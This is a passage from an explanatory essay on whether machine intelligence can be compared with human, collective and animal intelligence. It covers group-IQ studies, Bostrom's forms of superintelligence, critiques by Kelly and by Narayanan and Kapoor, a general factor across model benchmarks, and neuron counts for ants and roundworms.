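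Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to reproduce this in 2017 with 312 people but reached the opposite conclusion. In their three studies, the members' own IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns had no effect. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether the group factor exists at all. Woolley and other colleagues, led by Christoph Riedl, replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and the way members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

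Whichever side is right, these studies only rank small groups against each other. They don't show how many times as intelligent five people are as one, and nobody has tested whether the results extend to a company of 50,000 people, let alone to humanity. A large society also relies on writing, markets and laws, which let people use the work of others they will never meet.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) avoids some of these problems by distinguishing three ways a mind could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals.

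"A million times" has a clear meaning for speed and for the number of minds in a collective, but not for what those minds achieve together. Bostrom calculates that a simulated person running a million times faster than normal could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. He gives no number for quality of intelligence.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so in the long run they might be able to achieve the same things. If he is right, a large enough advantage in speed or numbers might produce an advantage in quality, though not by the same multiple.

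### One dimension or many

Some critics think the search for a common scale is a mistake. In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He described minds as combinations of many abilities, each strong or weak. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. Kelly expected machines to think in many new ways and to be better than people at some things but not overall.

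Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that intelligence matters less than power, the ability to change the world, and that people have always used tools to increase their power. A fair test would therefore compare AI with people who have good tools, including AI. They also think some tasks leave little room for improvement. For example, they predicted that AI would not forecast political events meaningfully better than trained people, because so much of what decides those events is unpredictable.

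If they are right about such tasks, more computation would not help much, and machines would exceed people by a small factor on some tasks and an enormous one on others. Other fields leave AI more room to surpass people than they expected. Research mathematics now looks like a task at which AI could race past people as it did in chess, though they thought few real-world mental tasks were like this. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude this year. Open-ended judgement fits their view better, and Kapoor told reporters that METR's results on tasks requiring it did not surprise him.

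One reply to the critics is that abilities go together in practice. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that those that did well on one test generally did well on the others. They identified a general factor like the one psychologists find in people. Larger models scored higher on it, with diminishing returns. Epoch AI's index can use one number per model to predict results on many benchmarks because the abilities they test are related.

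However, a general factor describes differences between models, so it can miss a weakness they all share. If every model improved at mathematics and essay-writing together but none could learn an unfamiliar game, the mathematics and essay scores would still be highly correlated. This is close to what happened with ARC-AGI-3 in March. The factor that separates strong models from weak ones may also differ from the factor that separates people, so a model's position among models doesn't show where it would rank among people.

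The better reply is that if a machine beats every person at reasoning, persuasion, planning, learning and everything else, it comes out ahead however one weighs the abilities, so no single scale is needed. Kelly's objection would not matter to anyone competing with such a machine. But this argument only justifies ranking the machine above people, and gives no grounds for saying that it is twice as intelligent as a person, or a million times. Today's models also don't yet meet the condition, given METR's results on judgement.

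A machine could transform an economy without leading on every dimension, for example if it were far ahead of people in science and programming but mediocre at comedy. Whether it counted as more intelligent than people would depend on how much weight someone gave to comedy.

### The rest of biology

The boldest forms of the claim compare machines with all biological intelligence, which includes far more than people. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, by a 2022 estimate, and an ant's brain has roughly 250,000 neurons, so ants together have about seven times as many neurons as all human brains. Soil also contains an estimated 4.4 × 10^20 roundworms. If each has about 300 neurons, like *C. elegans*, roundworms have about 190 times as many neurons as humanity.

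By this count, people have about half a per cent of the neurons in these three groups. Machines with the capacity of 21 million humanities, as in the worked example for a millionth of the Sun's power, would have only about 100,000 times the combined total. But a roundworm has few connections per neuron, with around 7,000 synapses in all, and the world's roundworms together have somewhere between half and four times as many synapses as humanity. Few people would say that these worms have anything close to humanity's intelligence, whichever count is used, which is a good reason to distrust such totals for machines too.

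Animals also have abilities that the tests in this section hardly measure. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds most of them over the following months. Bats catch insects in the dark by sound. Most of the benchmarks consist of text, code or puzzles on a screen, so they favour the kinds of thinking that people write down.

Comparative psychologists have developed tests for minds without language, and some researchers have adapted them for machines. The Animal-AI project puts agents in a simulated arena where they must find food, sometimes by going around a barrier or remembering where it went out of sight. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents from a 2019 competition. The two groups were about equally good at simple navigation, but the children were much better at taking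 detours and keeping track of hidden objects. Those agents are old, and current models might do much better.
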